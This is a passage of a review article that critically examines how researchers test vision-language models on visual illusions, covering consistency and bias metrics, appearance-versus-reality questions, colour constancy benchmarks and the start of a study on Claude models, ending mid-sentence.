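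The perturbed figures that Sun and colleagues describe as inverted reverse the correct answer without swapping the inducers between the targets. VI-Probe can therefore show whether a model notices a real difference inside a familiar figure, but not whether an illusion answer would switch sides if the inducers did. The direction measure in Watanabe's study is designed to test for that switch.

All the questions are about physical fact, such as "Are the two orange circles the same size?" The model writes out its reasons and then answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. To be correct on an original, the model must deny the illusion, as in the test by Vo and colleagues, so a high score on the originals doesn't show that a model sees as people do.

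### Consistent and wrong

Suppose that the discs really are unequal. A model can answer the two opposite questions in four ways:

| "Are they the same size?" | "Are they different sizes?" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Consistent and right |
| Yes | No | Coherent but wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Template fixation |
| No | No | Template fixation |

Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) is the share of pairs in which the two answers are opposites, as in the first two rows. Polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) is the share in which both answers are right. Two opposite answers are either both right or both wrong, so PFC − PFA is the share of coherent but wrong pairs. The template fixation index (TFI) is the share of pairs with the same answer twice, or 1 − PFC.

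Tossing a coin for every answer would give a consistency of 50% and an accuracy of 25%. A model that always answered that the targets were the same would be 100% consistent without using the image.

GPT-5 was consistent on 92.32% of pairs but right on only 61.24%, so it was consistent but wrong on 31.08%. A preference for "yes" can't explain those errors, because GPT-5 said "yes" to one question and "no" to its opposite. At the other extreme, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen3-VL reached 88.01% with 8 billion parameters, 84.70% with 32 billion and 88.43% with 235 billion.

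The 61.24% is exactly the average of GPT-5's accuracy on the four kinds of picture: 91.72% on originals, 4.45% on perturbed figures, 96.55% on equal controls and 52.24% on unequal controls. So nearly all its errors were on pictures where the targets really differed, and two-thirds of those errors were on pictures with the inducers present.

(The paper also gives GPT-5 a lower consistency of 82.51%, and attributes the gap to a different selection of picture types. That is hard to square with an accuracy that comes from the same four types in both places. Either figure is high enough for the argument about "yes".)

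### The illusion multiplier

A model that does badly on perturbed illusions may simply be bad at seeing small differences. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy from originals to perturbed figures by the corresponding drop on the controls. They call the result the illusion multiplier, *R*:

*R* = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on perturbed figures| / (|accuracy on equal controls − accuracy on unequal controls| + 0.001).

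The 0.001 prevents division by zero and otherwise makes no difference. For GPT-5 the calculation is

*R* = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97.

The drop was almost twice as large with the inducers as without them. For all the accuracies here, a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

| Model | Originals | Perturbed figures | Equal controls | Unequal controls | *R* |
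|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

The researchers derive three diagnoses from these results. A multiplier well above 1 indicates memory override, meaning that the model recognizes the illusion and gives the memorized answer whatever the picture shows. GPT-5 is their main example. A multiplier near 1, as with Claude Opus 4.1, indicates that perception and memory compete, with neither fully determining the answer. A multiplier below 1 indicates visual limits, because the model already struggles with the controls. They apply this diagnosis to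 the Qwen models.

Claude Haiku 4.5's multiplier of 0.23 is in the range taken to indicate visual limits, but the model did better on unequal controls than GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that Haiku relies mainly on perception and little on memory, so a low multiplier can reflect either poor or good vision.

The formula also uses absolute values, which removes the direction of the change. The clearest case is an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on the size illusions. Its accuracy rose from 19.83% on the originals to 66.94% on the perturbed figures, while its accuracy on the controls fell from 94.21% to 53.31%. Its multiplier is 1.15, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 1.04, although GPT-4o's accuracy on the illusions fell from 70.25% to 20.50%. Under the published rule, GPT-4o-mini would show mild memory override even though it mostly failed to give the textbook answer.

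A multiplier near 1 does not establish competition either. A model that answered "same" to everything would score 100% on originals and equal controls and 0% on the rest, which gives a multiplier of 1. Opus 4.1 reported about half of the differences in the controls, so it was not doing this. The inducers lowered its accuracy by about 21 points on both originals and perturbed figures, and the two losses cancelled in the ratio.

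Giving each model a single diagnosis also hides large differences between illusions. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the perturbed Müller-Lyer figures right with the fins in place, but none of the perturbed Ebbinghaus figures. For Anthropic's models, adding the inducers lowered accuracy by an average of 25.8 points on perturbed length illusions but only 2.1 points on colour illusions.

### A habit of answering "same"

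A model that recognizes the illusion would be expected to score high on originals and low on perturbed figures, but so would a model that tends to answer "same". In the controls, GPT-5 reported 52.24% of the real differences when the inducers were absent, so it didn't answer "same" regardless of the picture, though it may still have a weaker bias toward that answer.

A subtler response bias is harder to rule out. A model might answer "same" unless it detects a clear difference, and the surrounding rings or fins might make a difference harder to detect. Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell pictures apart from its tendency to favor one answer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to a similar task, in which models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

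For VI-Probe, let *H* be the share of unequal figures that a model calls different, and *F* the share of equal figures that it wrongly calls different. With *z* as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the two measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A *d*′ of 0 means that the model can't tell equal from unequal targets, and a *d*′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% accuracy. A positive *c* means a preference for "same" and a negative *c* a preference for "different". The published accuracies give these approximate values, if every pair that was not right counts as a wrong judgement:

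| Model | *d*′ with inducers | *d*′ without inducers | *c* with inducers | *c* without inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

All three models could distinguish equal from unequal targets fairly well without the inducers, but almost lost this ability when the inducers were present. The models differed mainly in their fallback answer. The inducers moved GPT-5 towards "same" and Haiku towards "different", while Opus's leaning stayed about the same.

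These values are too low to the extent that the failed pairs were inconsistent rather than wrong. This matters most for Haiku, which was consistent on only 68.59% of pairs. Still, its scores are poor evidence of superior perception. Sun and colleagues highlight Haiku's score of 96% on perturbed versions of the Ebbinghaus figure, compared with 0% to 29% for the larger Claude models, but Haiku got none of the originals right. A model that answered "different" whenever it saw the rings would have scored about the same.

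The same reasoning applies to the averages. As Sun and colleagues complain, averaging the scores on original and perturbed figures gives a result near 50% and so hides the contrast between them, but the average is still informative. A model that ignored the targets and gave coherent answers in any proportion would average 50%. All 15 models averaged below that on the illusions, eleven of them between 46.7% and 48.4% and the other four lower.

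Wang and Wang think an inherited human weakness is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, partly because the errors run in a single direction. The Gemini models they tested did err mostly towards the textbook answer, and so did GPT-5. But Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini often erred in the opposite direction, calling equal targets unequal when the inducers were present. GPT-4o-mini got 94.21% of the equal controls right and 19.83% of the originals, which is roughly how a person answering by eye would do. The researchers attribute its low score on the originals to a lack of memorized answers, which leaves the model to rely on visual analysis. But accurate visual analysis would have found the original targets equal, so the inducers either distorted the model's estimate of size or prompted it to say "different" for some other reason.

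### Whether the models could see the changes

Sun and colleagues give two further reasons to think that GPT-5 fails because it relies on memory. The first is that, as the perturbation increased over ten strengths, GPT-5's accuracy on unequal controls fell from about 70% to 25%, while its accuracy on perturbed illusions stayed between 0% and 5%. They take the flat accuracy on illusions as a sign that memory had completely overridden the picture. They also used human judgements on a subset of the images to find the strength at which people detect the change about 95% of the time. Most models were already failing on the illusions at lower strengths.

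In the control curve, accuracy falls as strength increases, and the paper does not explain why. It should rise, because a larger difference between two bare discs should be easier to see. The paper also describes the gap between GPT-5's two curves as constant at about 62 points, which is impossible if one falls by 45 points and the other is flat. For Opus 4.1, it reports that accuracy on perturbed illusions rises from 22% to 40% with strength, but elsewhere that it is 18% at full strength. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the curves can't show much about either model.

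The second reason comes from a test in which the targets are missing. Sun and colleagues showed models only the Müller-Lyer fins, or only the surrounding circles of the Ebbinghaus figure, and asked the usual pair of questions. GPT-5 replied every time that the absent lines were equal and that the absent discs were the same size. The model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't object to the question, but it could have answered "no" to both questions.

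This suggests that models recognize the figure, though the gaps between the fins were presumably equal and a model could have mistaken them for the lines. There also seem to have been only 11 such images per illusion. Haiku called the lines equal in all of the pictures without lines but in only 55% of the originals, which is some evidence against the idea that it lacks memorized answers.

### Telling models to ignore what they know

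If recall is the problem, telling a model to disregard its knowledge should help. Sun and colleagues added instructions to "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image", to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, and to weigh the evidence for "equal" and for "not equal" before answering. They report the results for the size illusions.

| GPT-5, size illusions | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
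|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 98.35% | 14.05% | −84.30 |
| Perturbed figures | 1.98% | 65.95% | +63.97 |
| Equal controls | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00 |
| Unequal controls | 59.92% | 65.37% | +5.45 |

The researchers regard this as a switch from memory to visual analysis, and they take the 65.95% on perturbed figures as proof that GPT-5 could see the differences all along. But if the instruction had restored accurate vision, GPT-5 should have stayed mostly right on the originals, because their targets really are equal. Instead, its average over originals and perturbed figures fell from 50.2% to 40.0%.

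The controls are evidence that the instruction did not simply make GPT-5 answer "different" more often. GPT-5 still called every pair of equal targets equal when there were no inducers, and it reported only slightly more of the real differences. The large change in its answers was specific to pictures with inducers.

GPT-5 may therefore have begun to report an illusion. If its visual representation exaggerated the size of the disc among small circles, the two discs would seem unequal once it set aside the textbook fact. This would explain why it began to get the originals wrong but still got the equal controls right. In some perturbed figures, the real difference would cancel the distortion, so GPT-5 should call the targets equal. The third of perturbed figures that it still got wrong may include such cases, but we can't tell from scores averaged over all strengths.

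A learned description of the illusion would produce the same results without any distorted representation. GPT-5 may recognize the Ebbinghaus figure and have learned both that the discs are equal and that they look unequal. When told to rely on direct perception and ignore prior knowledge, it could reasonably take the question to be about appearance and report that the discs look unequal.

It would help to follow up by asking which disc is larger. VI-Probe doesn't include this question, so it counts a "different" based on the rings the same as one based on the real sizes. If GPT-5 chose the disc surrounded by small circles, and changed its answer when the rings were swapped, its answers would at least depend on the figure.

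The experiment does show that GPT-5's answer of "same" on the originals depended heavily on the prompt. This favours recall over the explanation that the inducers merely obscured the targets and the model gave its default answer. If the model couldn't make out the sizes, there would be no particular reason for its answers to change on the originals but not on the bare controls.

Other models changed less. Opus 4.1 lost 18.18 points on originals and gained 21.16 on perturbed figures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 21.49 and gained 22.90. When the gain and the loss are nearly equal, a change in the preferred answer is enough to explain both. Three small Qwen2.5-VL models improved on both kinds of figure, though from very low starting points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 26.45 points on originals and 13.30 on perturbed figures.

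With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 15.62% to 55.70% on unequal controls and stayed at 100% on equal ones. The model could evidently detect many differences that it hadn't reported, which casts doubt on the diagnosis of visual limits in its case. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL models gained at most about five points on those unequal controls, so poor vision remains a plausible explanation for them.

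When Sun and colleagues added visual aids, either grids or alignment marks, to the size illusions, 13 of the 15 models did better on the original figures and 13 did worse on the perturbed ones. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41.07% to 23.22% on the perturbed figures. Sun and colleagues think that the marks strengthened the association with the textbook figure. This is plausible, because such marks are often drawn on illusions in books to prove that the lines are equal. Zha and colleagues succeeded with different aids, several of which removed the inducers or laid one target over the other.

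### Why steady answers are weak evidence

Asking opposite questions is a stricter test than asking one question many times, because a model can give the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to the image. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, repeated each request 50 times at temperature 1, and told the models to give only their choice, without reasoning.

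One picture was the checker-shadow illusion, in which squares A and B are the same shade of grey but look different because one lies in shadow. The instruction was to pick one of the two squares at random. The researchers scored the choices with a randomness index based on entropy:

RI = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *K*,

where *p*ₖ is the share of choices that went to option *k* and *K* is the number of options. With two squares, the index is 0 if the model always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

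Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00 when the instruction was in English, choosing the same square all 50 times. It scored 0.98 in Chinese, which corresponds to a split of 29 to 21. GPT-5.1 scored 0.24 in English, which means 48 choices to 2, and 0.94 in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.00 in both languages.

Sonnet 4.6 received the same checker shadow image in both languages, but the stability of its answers depended on the language of the instruction. The English results alone might have suggested that it had a perfectly stable perception of the illusion. Its answers could also be stable without an image. When asked in English to simulate a fair coin toss, it answered "tails" almost every time.

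The Ebbinghaus figure gave equally erratic results. Sonnet 4.6 again went from 0.00 in English to 0.92 in Chinese, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 0.98 in English to 0.00 in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues go too far in taking the preferences as a sign that models are not immune to these illusions. Nobody asked the models which square looked lighter or which disc looked bigger, and a preference for one side or letter would produce the same numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate position from illusion without mirrored pictures.

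In some English trials, Kimi explained that it had chosen the disc among the *larger* circles because that disc appeared larger, which is the reverse of the human illusion. Zheng and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the surrounding circles caused the choice. But Kimi could just as well have generated the explanation to fit a choice it had already made.

Small changes in wording within one language can also alter what a model reports. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked eight small open models whether they could detect a pattern in images of filtered noise. They varied the pattern's fineness and contrast, and used 25 versions of the question. Ten changed the noun ("pattern", "structure", "motif"), ten added a word such as "visible" or "noticeable", and five changed the word order.

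For each question and each level of fineness, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers as contrast increased:

*P*(*c*) = 1 − exp(−(*c*/*α*)^*β*).

Here *c* is the contrast, *α* sets the position of the curve and *β* its steepness. The detection threshold is the contrast at which half of the model's answers are "yes", and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. If wording had no effect, all 25 questions would give the same threshold for the same images.

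The wording of the question affected some models much more than others. The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more stable. Part of this variation is legitimate, because the questions are not all equivalent. An observer shown filtered noise should answer "yes" to "Is there a noise on the image?" even if they would hesitate to call it a design or a motif. The five changes of word order are a fairer test, but the published stability scores combine all 25 versions of the question.

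Even so, a threshold measured with a single wording may partly reflect how a model interprets that wording. So might the size of an illusion, if a tester measured it by increasing a real difference until the model's answer changed. Results that are stable across wordings aren't necessarily human-like, either. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the closest of the eight models to human sensitivity in absolute terms, but the shape of its sensitivity curve correlated with the human curve at only 0.54, compared with 0.84 for the much less stable InternVL2.5-8B.

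## Asking what is there and asking how it looks

"Which disc is bigger?" and "Which disc looks bigger?" have different answers for an Ebbinghaus figure, so a model's answer should change between them, as it shouldn't for most changes of wording. In most pictures the disc that looks bigger is bigger, so people rarely need to say which question they mean. A person asked "Which is bigger?" about an Ebbinghaus figure could reasonably answer "the left one" or "neither". A model that answers "the left one" may have got the sizes wrong, or may have correctly described how the figure looks.

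*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an image's actual features, which it has, from its apparent features, which it appears to have. The paper criticizes earlier tests for not separating the two, because testers couldn't tell which one a model was answering about.

Pictures of scenes add a second ambiguity. One IllusionVQA image shows cars at different distances that take up equal areas of the picture, and the question is which car is the largest. The benchmark counts "all the same size" as correct, which is true of the shapes on the page. But a distant car that takes up as much of the picture as a near one must be larger, so "the farthest car" is also correct if the question is about the scene.

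Moll and Tomasello (2011), in *Three-Year-Olds Understand Appearance and Reality*, point out that "look like" sometimes states a probable fact ("Looks like she's home!") and sometimes marks a contrast with reality ("This plastic flower looks real!"), so the wording alone does not settle which is meant. Psychologists have asked children paired questions about appearance and reality for decades. In 1983 Flavell and colleagues let preschoolers handle a sponge that looked like a rock, then asked what it looked like and what it really was. Most four- and five-year-olds answered both questions correctly, but most three-year-olds said that it was a sponge and looked like one. Questions about colour tend to produce the opposite mistake. Young children who see milk behind a red filter mostly say that the liquid is red.

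The wording of the question explains some of these mistakes. Hansen and Markman found in 2005 that preschoolers did significantly better when the experimenter made it clear that "looks like" implied a contrast with reality. Moll and Tomasello had 24 three-year-olds choose between pairs such as a chocolate bar and an eraser that looked like one. The children picked the right object 69% of the time when the experimenter asked for the real thing and 62% when she asked for the one that only looked like it. Guessing would give 50%. A second group, who had to give both answers about a single object, mostly failed. A VLM that mixes up the two answers for an illusion may likewise have misinterpreted the question, or it may distinguish appearance from reality but be unable to apply that distinction to a single picture.

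### Genuine and fake illusions

To make the questions clear, Shinozaki and colleagues put an explanation before each one. For actual features, they told the model to judge what the figure really has, "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". For apparent features, they told it to answer "as you see it". The questions were short, such as "Which red circle is bigger?" and "Which red circle appears bigger?", and the model could answer left, right or the same.

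The researchers used only abstract drawings, which avoids the problem with the cars. They took 15 well-known illusions and drew two genuine versions of each, which differed slightly in angle or colour. Every genuine illusion had a matching fake that kept the inducers but had a real difference in the direction of the illusion. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the disc among small circles really is bigger, as it appears to be. Every genuine and fake figure also had a control image without the inducers, for a total of 120 images.

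Fifty-two people then answered the same questions about 68 of the images, which covered all 15 illusions. The researchers took the most common reply to each question as the human answer. Only 28.9% of people saw a difference in length in one drawing of the Ponzo illusion, so the researchers dropped all eight images of that illusion, leaving 112 images of 14 illusions. Other studies, including Watanabe's, take the expected human answer from the literature. This is risky because a new version of even a famous figure may not produce the illusion, as the Ponzo drawing shows.

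The main results, without worked examples or other help in the prompt, were:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions: both answers right | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusions: both right | 14.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fake illusions: only appearance right | 81.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Fakes without inducers: both right | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100.0% |
| Fakes without inducers: only appearance right | 38.1% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

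Two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT got both answers right on only 0.0% and 7.1% of genuine illusions, so the researchers did not test them on the fakes.

GPT-4o's lead over people on the genuine illusions means less than it seems to. The human score of 62.5% appears to be a share of drawings rather than of individual replies, since it equals 10 of the 16 genuine drawings that people judged and the researchers kept. People also couldn't get the appearance question wrong, because their most common answer was used as the correct one. All their errors were about what was actually there, and many of these concerned colour illusions, where nobody can tell by looking that two patches match. A model trained on the usual explanation would beat people on those illusions without using the image.

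The researchers scored a model on a fake only if it had answered both questions correctly for the matching genuine illusion. That left 21 fakes for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5, whereas the human score includes every fake that people saw. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly on 3 of its 21 fakes. On another 17, it correctly reported how the figure looked but was wrong about what was there, typically saying that the targets were really the same.

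Because the selection favours figures for which GPT-4o had already answered "same" to the factual question, whether from recognition or habit, the 14.3% doesn't estimate its accuracy on fakes in general. The selection still suits the researchers' question. If GPT-4o had found the genuine discs equal by comparing them, it should have changed its answer when one became bigger. Distorted vision can't explain the failure either, because the inducers in a fake would make the real difference between the discs look larger.

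The right answer to the appearance question is the same for the fakes as for the genuine illusion, and only the right answer to the factual question changes. On the fakes, answers to the appearance question therefore carry little information.

GPT-4o did much better on the fakes without inducers than on those with them, which fits the researchers' view that the familiar figure had misled it. Claude 3.5 got both answers right on only 2 of the 17 fakes without inducers. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards "same" because the two targets resemble each other, but this should have affected the appearance answers too, and Claude got all 17 of those right. It apparently detected that one bare disc was bigger and named the correct one, but then answered that the difference wasn't real.

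The prompt may have encouraged this. Both explanations contrast how the figure appears with what it has, which could hint that the figure is an illusion, much like the false label in Ullman's second round. Even so, Claude usually didn't report an apparent difference where there was none. It got the appearance question wrong on 25% of the bare versions of the genuine illusions, whose targets are equal. So its appearance answers depended a lot on the image, even though its factual answers hardly did. If the researchers had asked only which disc is bigger, Claude would have seemed unable to detect the difference.

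Seventeen images is a small sample, and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o are old models. The newer Claude models in Watanabe's study distinguish the two questions far better. But the result on fakes was stable across prompts. Neither a worked example nor a series of self-checking steps raised the share of correct answer pairs above 21.4% for either model.

### New illusions in realistic pictures

An earlier experiment addressed the problem of famous figures differently, by making thousands of illusions that no model could have seen. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, were concerned that IllusionVQA had this problem. When they asked GPT-4o to explain the IllusionVQA images, 59.3% of the replies included phrases like "well-known" or "famous".

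Their dataset has 19,000 images, about half of them illusions and half controls. In the 8,000 contrast images, two patches lie on backgrounds of different brightness, which can make identical patches look different. In the 9,000 stripe images, black stripes run between coloured ones and change how the colours look. For both types, a program drew a simple pattern and an image generator turned it into a realistic scene, such as a baseball player between two stretches of wall. The other 2,000 images are photographs under a coloured filter. In one, an athlete's uniform looks red although none of its pixels are red.

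Five people from a group of 241 judged each image. An image counted as an illusion if it deceived most of them, and as a control if all five gave the answer that matched the pixels. The selected illusions therefore do deceive people, although only 21.6% of them deceived all five judges.

On the contrast and stripe images, the VLMs GPT-4o, Gemini and the open model LLaVA did only slightly better than random guessing even when there was no illusion. Mao and colleagues therefore concentrated on open models and first fine-tuned them (trained them further) on images without illusions until the models could compare colours. The models then got more than 75% of the control images right, but far fewer of the illusions.

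Each question began with a phrase such as "Based on pixel values" or "Based on human perception". The phrase made little difference. The table shows the results for one version of LLaVA on the contrast illusions, before and after a second round of training:

| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), contrast illusions | Matches the pixels | Matches people | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, asked about pixel values | 35.4% | 41.2% | 23.4% |
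| Before, asked about human perception | 32.4% | 37.4% | 30.2% |
| After, asked about pixel values | 83.9% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| After, asked about human perception | 8.1% | 79.0% | 12.9% |

The first two rows do not show that the model had no grasp of the difference between fact and appearance, because the fine-tuning may have taught it to ignore that difference. The training questions included one of the two phrases at random, or neither, and in images without illusions the correct answer is the same for both. This training would encourage a model to ignore the phrases.

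In the second round, Mao and colleagues included illusions and paired one phrase with what the pixels show and the other with what people had said. The model then separated the two questions well. This is not evidence of how the images look to the model, because the training consisted of predicting human replies. It is a clear case of a model applying a learned description to pictures it had never seen.

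Answers that match neither the pixels nor human perception deserve more attention, because they help show whether a model's errors are human-like. If two patches are identical and people call the left one darker, the only other wrong option is to call the right one darker. A model with a human-like illusion should choose the human side much more often than the opposite side. Before the second round, LLaVA showed only a modest preference for the human side on contrast illusions when asked about pixels, choosing it 41.2% of the time and the opposite side 23.4%. For stripe illusions, it chose the human side 35.2% of the time and the opposite side 34.5%, and the other 30.3% of its answers matched the pixels. This is close to what random choice among three options would produce. The stripes clearly disrupted the model's answers, but there is hardly any sign that they pushed them in the human direction.

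The result was stronger for filter illusions. LLaVA had to name the colour in its own words, so it was unlikely to match people's answers by chance. It still matched them 67.8% of the time when asked about pixels and 64.6% when asked about human perception.

Model size had the same effect that Zhang and colleagues had reported. In the OFA and Unified-IO model families, larger versions gave more human-like answers to contrast illusions and fewer answers that matched the pixels, even though the question asked for pixel values.

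### Visual causes and learned causes

Mao and colleagues conclude that both vision and prior knowledge contribute to these errors. To test the role of vision, they trained several image-only networks to say which of two rectangles was darker, or whether they matched. The networks learned from 6,000 simple images without illusions and got over 95% right on new images of that kind, but their accuracy fell on illusions. These networks had never read a caption, so a model can make errors on illusions without having learned how people describe them. This doesn't show that VLMs make their errors for the same reason, and part of the drop may reflect the lack of illusions in the training set.

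LLaVA and people both made more errors when the patches were close in colour to their backgrounds, when there were more stripes, and when the two patches of a contrast illusion were side by side rather than one above the other. These changes in the error rate are harder to explain by recognition of a figure, but a comparison can also become more difficult without producing an illusion. Data on whether the extra errors went to the side that people chose would be more informative. *ColorBench* (2025) also hints that models use the colours themselves, because colour helps them with most of its tasks but in some examples leads them to wrong answers about colour illusions.

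The evidence for prior knowledge is less direct. Mao and colleagues asked a multilingual model, PALO, about contrast illusions in English, Chinese and Russian. They compared its accuracy for each colour with how often the training text qualified that colour's name, as in "dark red". In English, about half of the uses of "red" were qualified. The model's answers tended to match the pixels more often for colours with more varied descriptions. They infer that richer vocabulary makes a model more sensitive to a colour. This is possible, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of colour words, and colours that people describe in more detail may also be more common in the training images.

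They also gave GPT-4o two versions of a contrast illusion, one from the web and one newly generated, in which the squares were the same shade of grey. GPT-4o recognized the web version and said that its squares matched, but it said that the squares in the new version were different. Recognizing the illusion seems to have kept GPT-4o from making the error on the web version, though a single pair of images proves little.

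Mao and colleagues compared filter illusions in pictures of single objects, groups of objects and full scenes. Both LLaVA and people were deceived least by single objects and most by full scenes. The researchers attribute this to common-sense knowledge, since a full scene offers more objects from which to infer the original colours. But if a model infers those colours correctly, it isn't clear that it has been deceived.

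### The colour of a thing and the colour of its pixels

"What colour is the athlete's uniform?" sounds like a question about the uniform itself. If the uniform is red and the photograph has a green filter over it, "red" is the right answer, even though the pixels are grey or green. People can assign a stable colour to an object despite changes in the light, an ability vision scientists call colour constancy. A model shown a filter illusion might report the colour of the pixels, the apparent colour or the likely colour of the surface. The last two are usually the same, so a reply of "red" does not show which of them the model reported.

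In ordinary conditions, people are extremely good at judging an object's colour when the lighting changes. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, had 16 people bring in familiar objects, took the objects away, and asked the participants to pick the matching colours from 1,600 chips. They did this in daylight and in rooms with coloured filters on the windows. With the filters, they chose the same chip as in daylight half the time, and either that chip or a close neighbour 90% of the time.

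The researchers turned the choices into an index. Let *a* be the colour coordinates of the chosen chip in daylight, *b* the coordinates of that same chip in the filtered light, and *c* those of the chip that the person chose in the filtered light. The index is

(*c* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|².

The score is 1 if the person picks the same chip again. It is 0 if they pick a chip that sends the same light to the eye as the first one did in daylight, as someone matching pixels would. The average was 0.94, so these people were right for any practical purpose, although they would count as almost completely deceived if the question were about pixels.

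Laboratory tests have often found much lower constancy, partly because of the instructions. Gegenfurtner and colleagues explain that constancy is quite low when people adjust a patch until it appears the same as another under different light, and higher when they adjust it to look as if both came from the same paper. Radonjić and Brainard, in *The nature of instructional effects in color constancy*, compared such instructions and found that asking about the surface gave high constancy but large differences between people, while neutral instructions gave low constancy and smaller differences. They suggest that people answer the neutral question from how the colour looks and the surface question partly by reasoning about the light. So even human answers about colour come from more than one process, and changing the question may change which process produces the answer.

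Researchers have begun to test constancy in VLMs as an ability in its own right. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models on about 250 tasks, mostly using photographs and videos. The tasks cover constancy of colour, size (a distant car does not seem to shrink) and shape (a round plate still seems round from the side). Average accuracy was 58.8% for colour, 58.4% for size and 72.3% for shape. Individual models scored from below 20% to above 90%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the best.

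Constancy tests and illusion tests score answers in opposite ways. A model that identifies an object's true colour in tinted light passes a constancy test, but Mao and colleagues would count the same answer to a question about pixels as a sign that the model was deceived. IllusionVQA marks a model wrong for naming the farthest car as the largest, although size constancy requires taking a car's distance into account when judging its size.

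This may help explain why larger models seem more prone to illusions. In the constancy tests, models ten times larger scored on average about 10 percentage points higher on the colour tasks and 13 points higher on the size tasks. If larger models are better at allowing for light and distance, they should also give more human-like answers about illusions that depend on those cues. This connection is speculative, because the studies used different models and size explained only about 10% of the variation in colour scores.

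A correct answer about a familiar object may not show constancy, since a model can label a wall white because most walls are. Sun, Wang and colleagues similarly ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, a real ability to allow for changed conditions, or only "correlational" constancy, which results from having seen enough similar data.

The newest study of constancy largely avoids this problem by using artificial objects with no typical appearance. For *AppCon-Bench* (2026), Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia rendered blobs, spheres and bumpy shapes in 135 materials under six kinds of lighting, then compared 12 open VLMs with 420 people. One task was to say which of two objects had the same material as a reference object. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time when the lighting changed, slightly ahead of people at 77.3%. When the shape changed, it scored 74.1%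 and people scored 83.1%. A model can't recall the material of a new blob, so the lighting result is good evidence that it can allow for changed light to some extent.

Another task had separate questions about fact and appearance. Given two objects, the model had to say whether they were made of the same material, which looked glossier and which looked more metallic. When only the lighting differed, people reported a difference in gloss in 62.8% of cases, and Qwen was about as sensitive to the lighting. The same lighting environments also made objects look glossier or duller to both people and Qwen. This is hard to attribute to recall, since there is no standard caption for how glossy an object looks under particular lighting.

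Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues examined pairs whose material properties really differed and that Qwen had described as differing in both gloss and metallic look. Qwen still called 39.5% of these pairs the same material, compared with 14% for people. Claude 3.5 made a similar mistake with the bare discs when it reported that they looked different but denied that they really differed. Qwen's mistake is easier to explain, because the lighting or the shape could have accounted for the differences it reported. Qwen was also not shown a famous illusion, so a model can wrongly dismiss a real difference as mere appearance without remembering any illusion.

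## Whether illusion reports survive being told the truth

People still report seeing an illusion after they are told the truth about the picture. To test whether a VLM does the same, one has to tell it the truth and then ask how the picture looks. Watanabe ran such a test in October 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

### The instruction ladder

The 25 illusions consist of eleven geometric figures, five illusions of lightness, three of colour, three still pictures that seem to move, two figures with illusory contours and one that involves depth. Watanabe drew each in three forms (normal, reversed and a control) and made four drawings of each form that differ in colour, line width, size and position, for a total of 300 images.

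For 13 of the illusions, the answer is one of two options, such as the top or bottom line, and reversing the inducers switches the expected answer to the other option. The remaining 12 have yes-or-no questions, such as whether two lines look parallel, whose expected answers stay the same after reversal. For example, the reversed Hering figure makes straight lines seem to bow inwards instead of outwards, so they still look curved.

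Watanabe asked about every image with eight different instructions:

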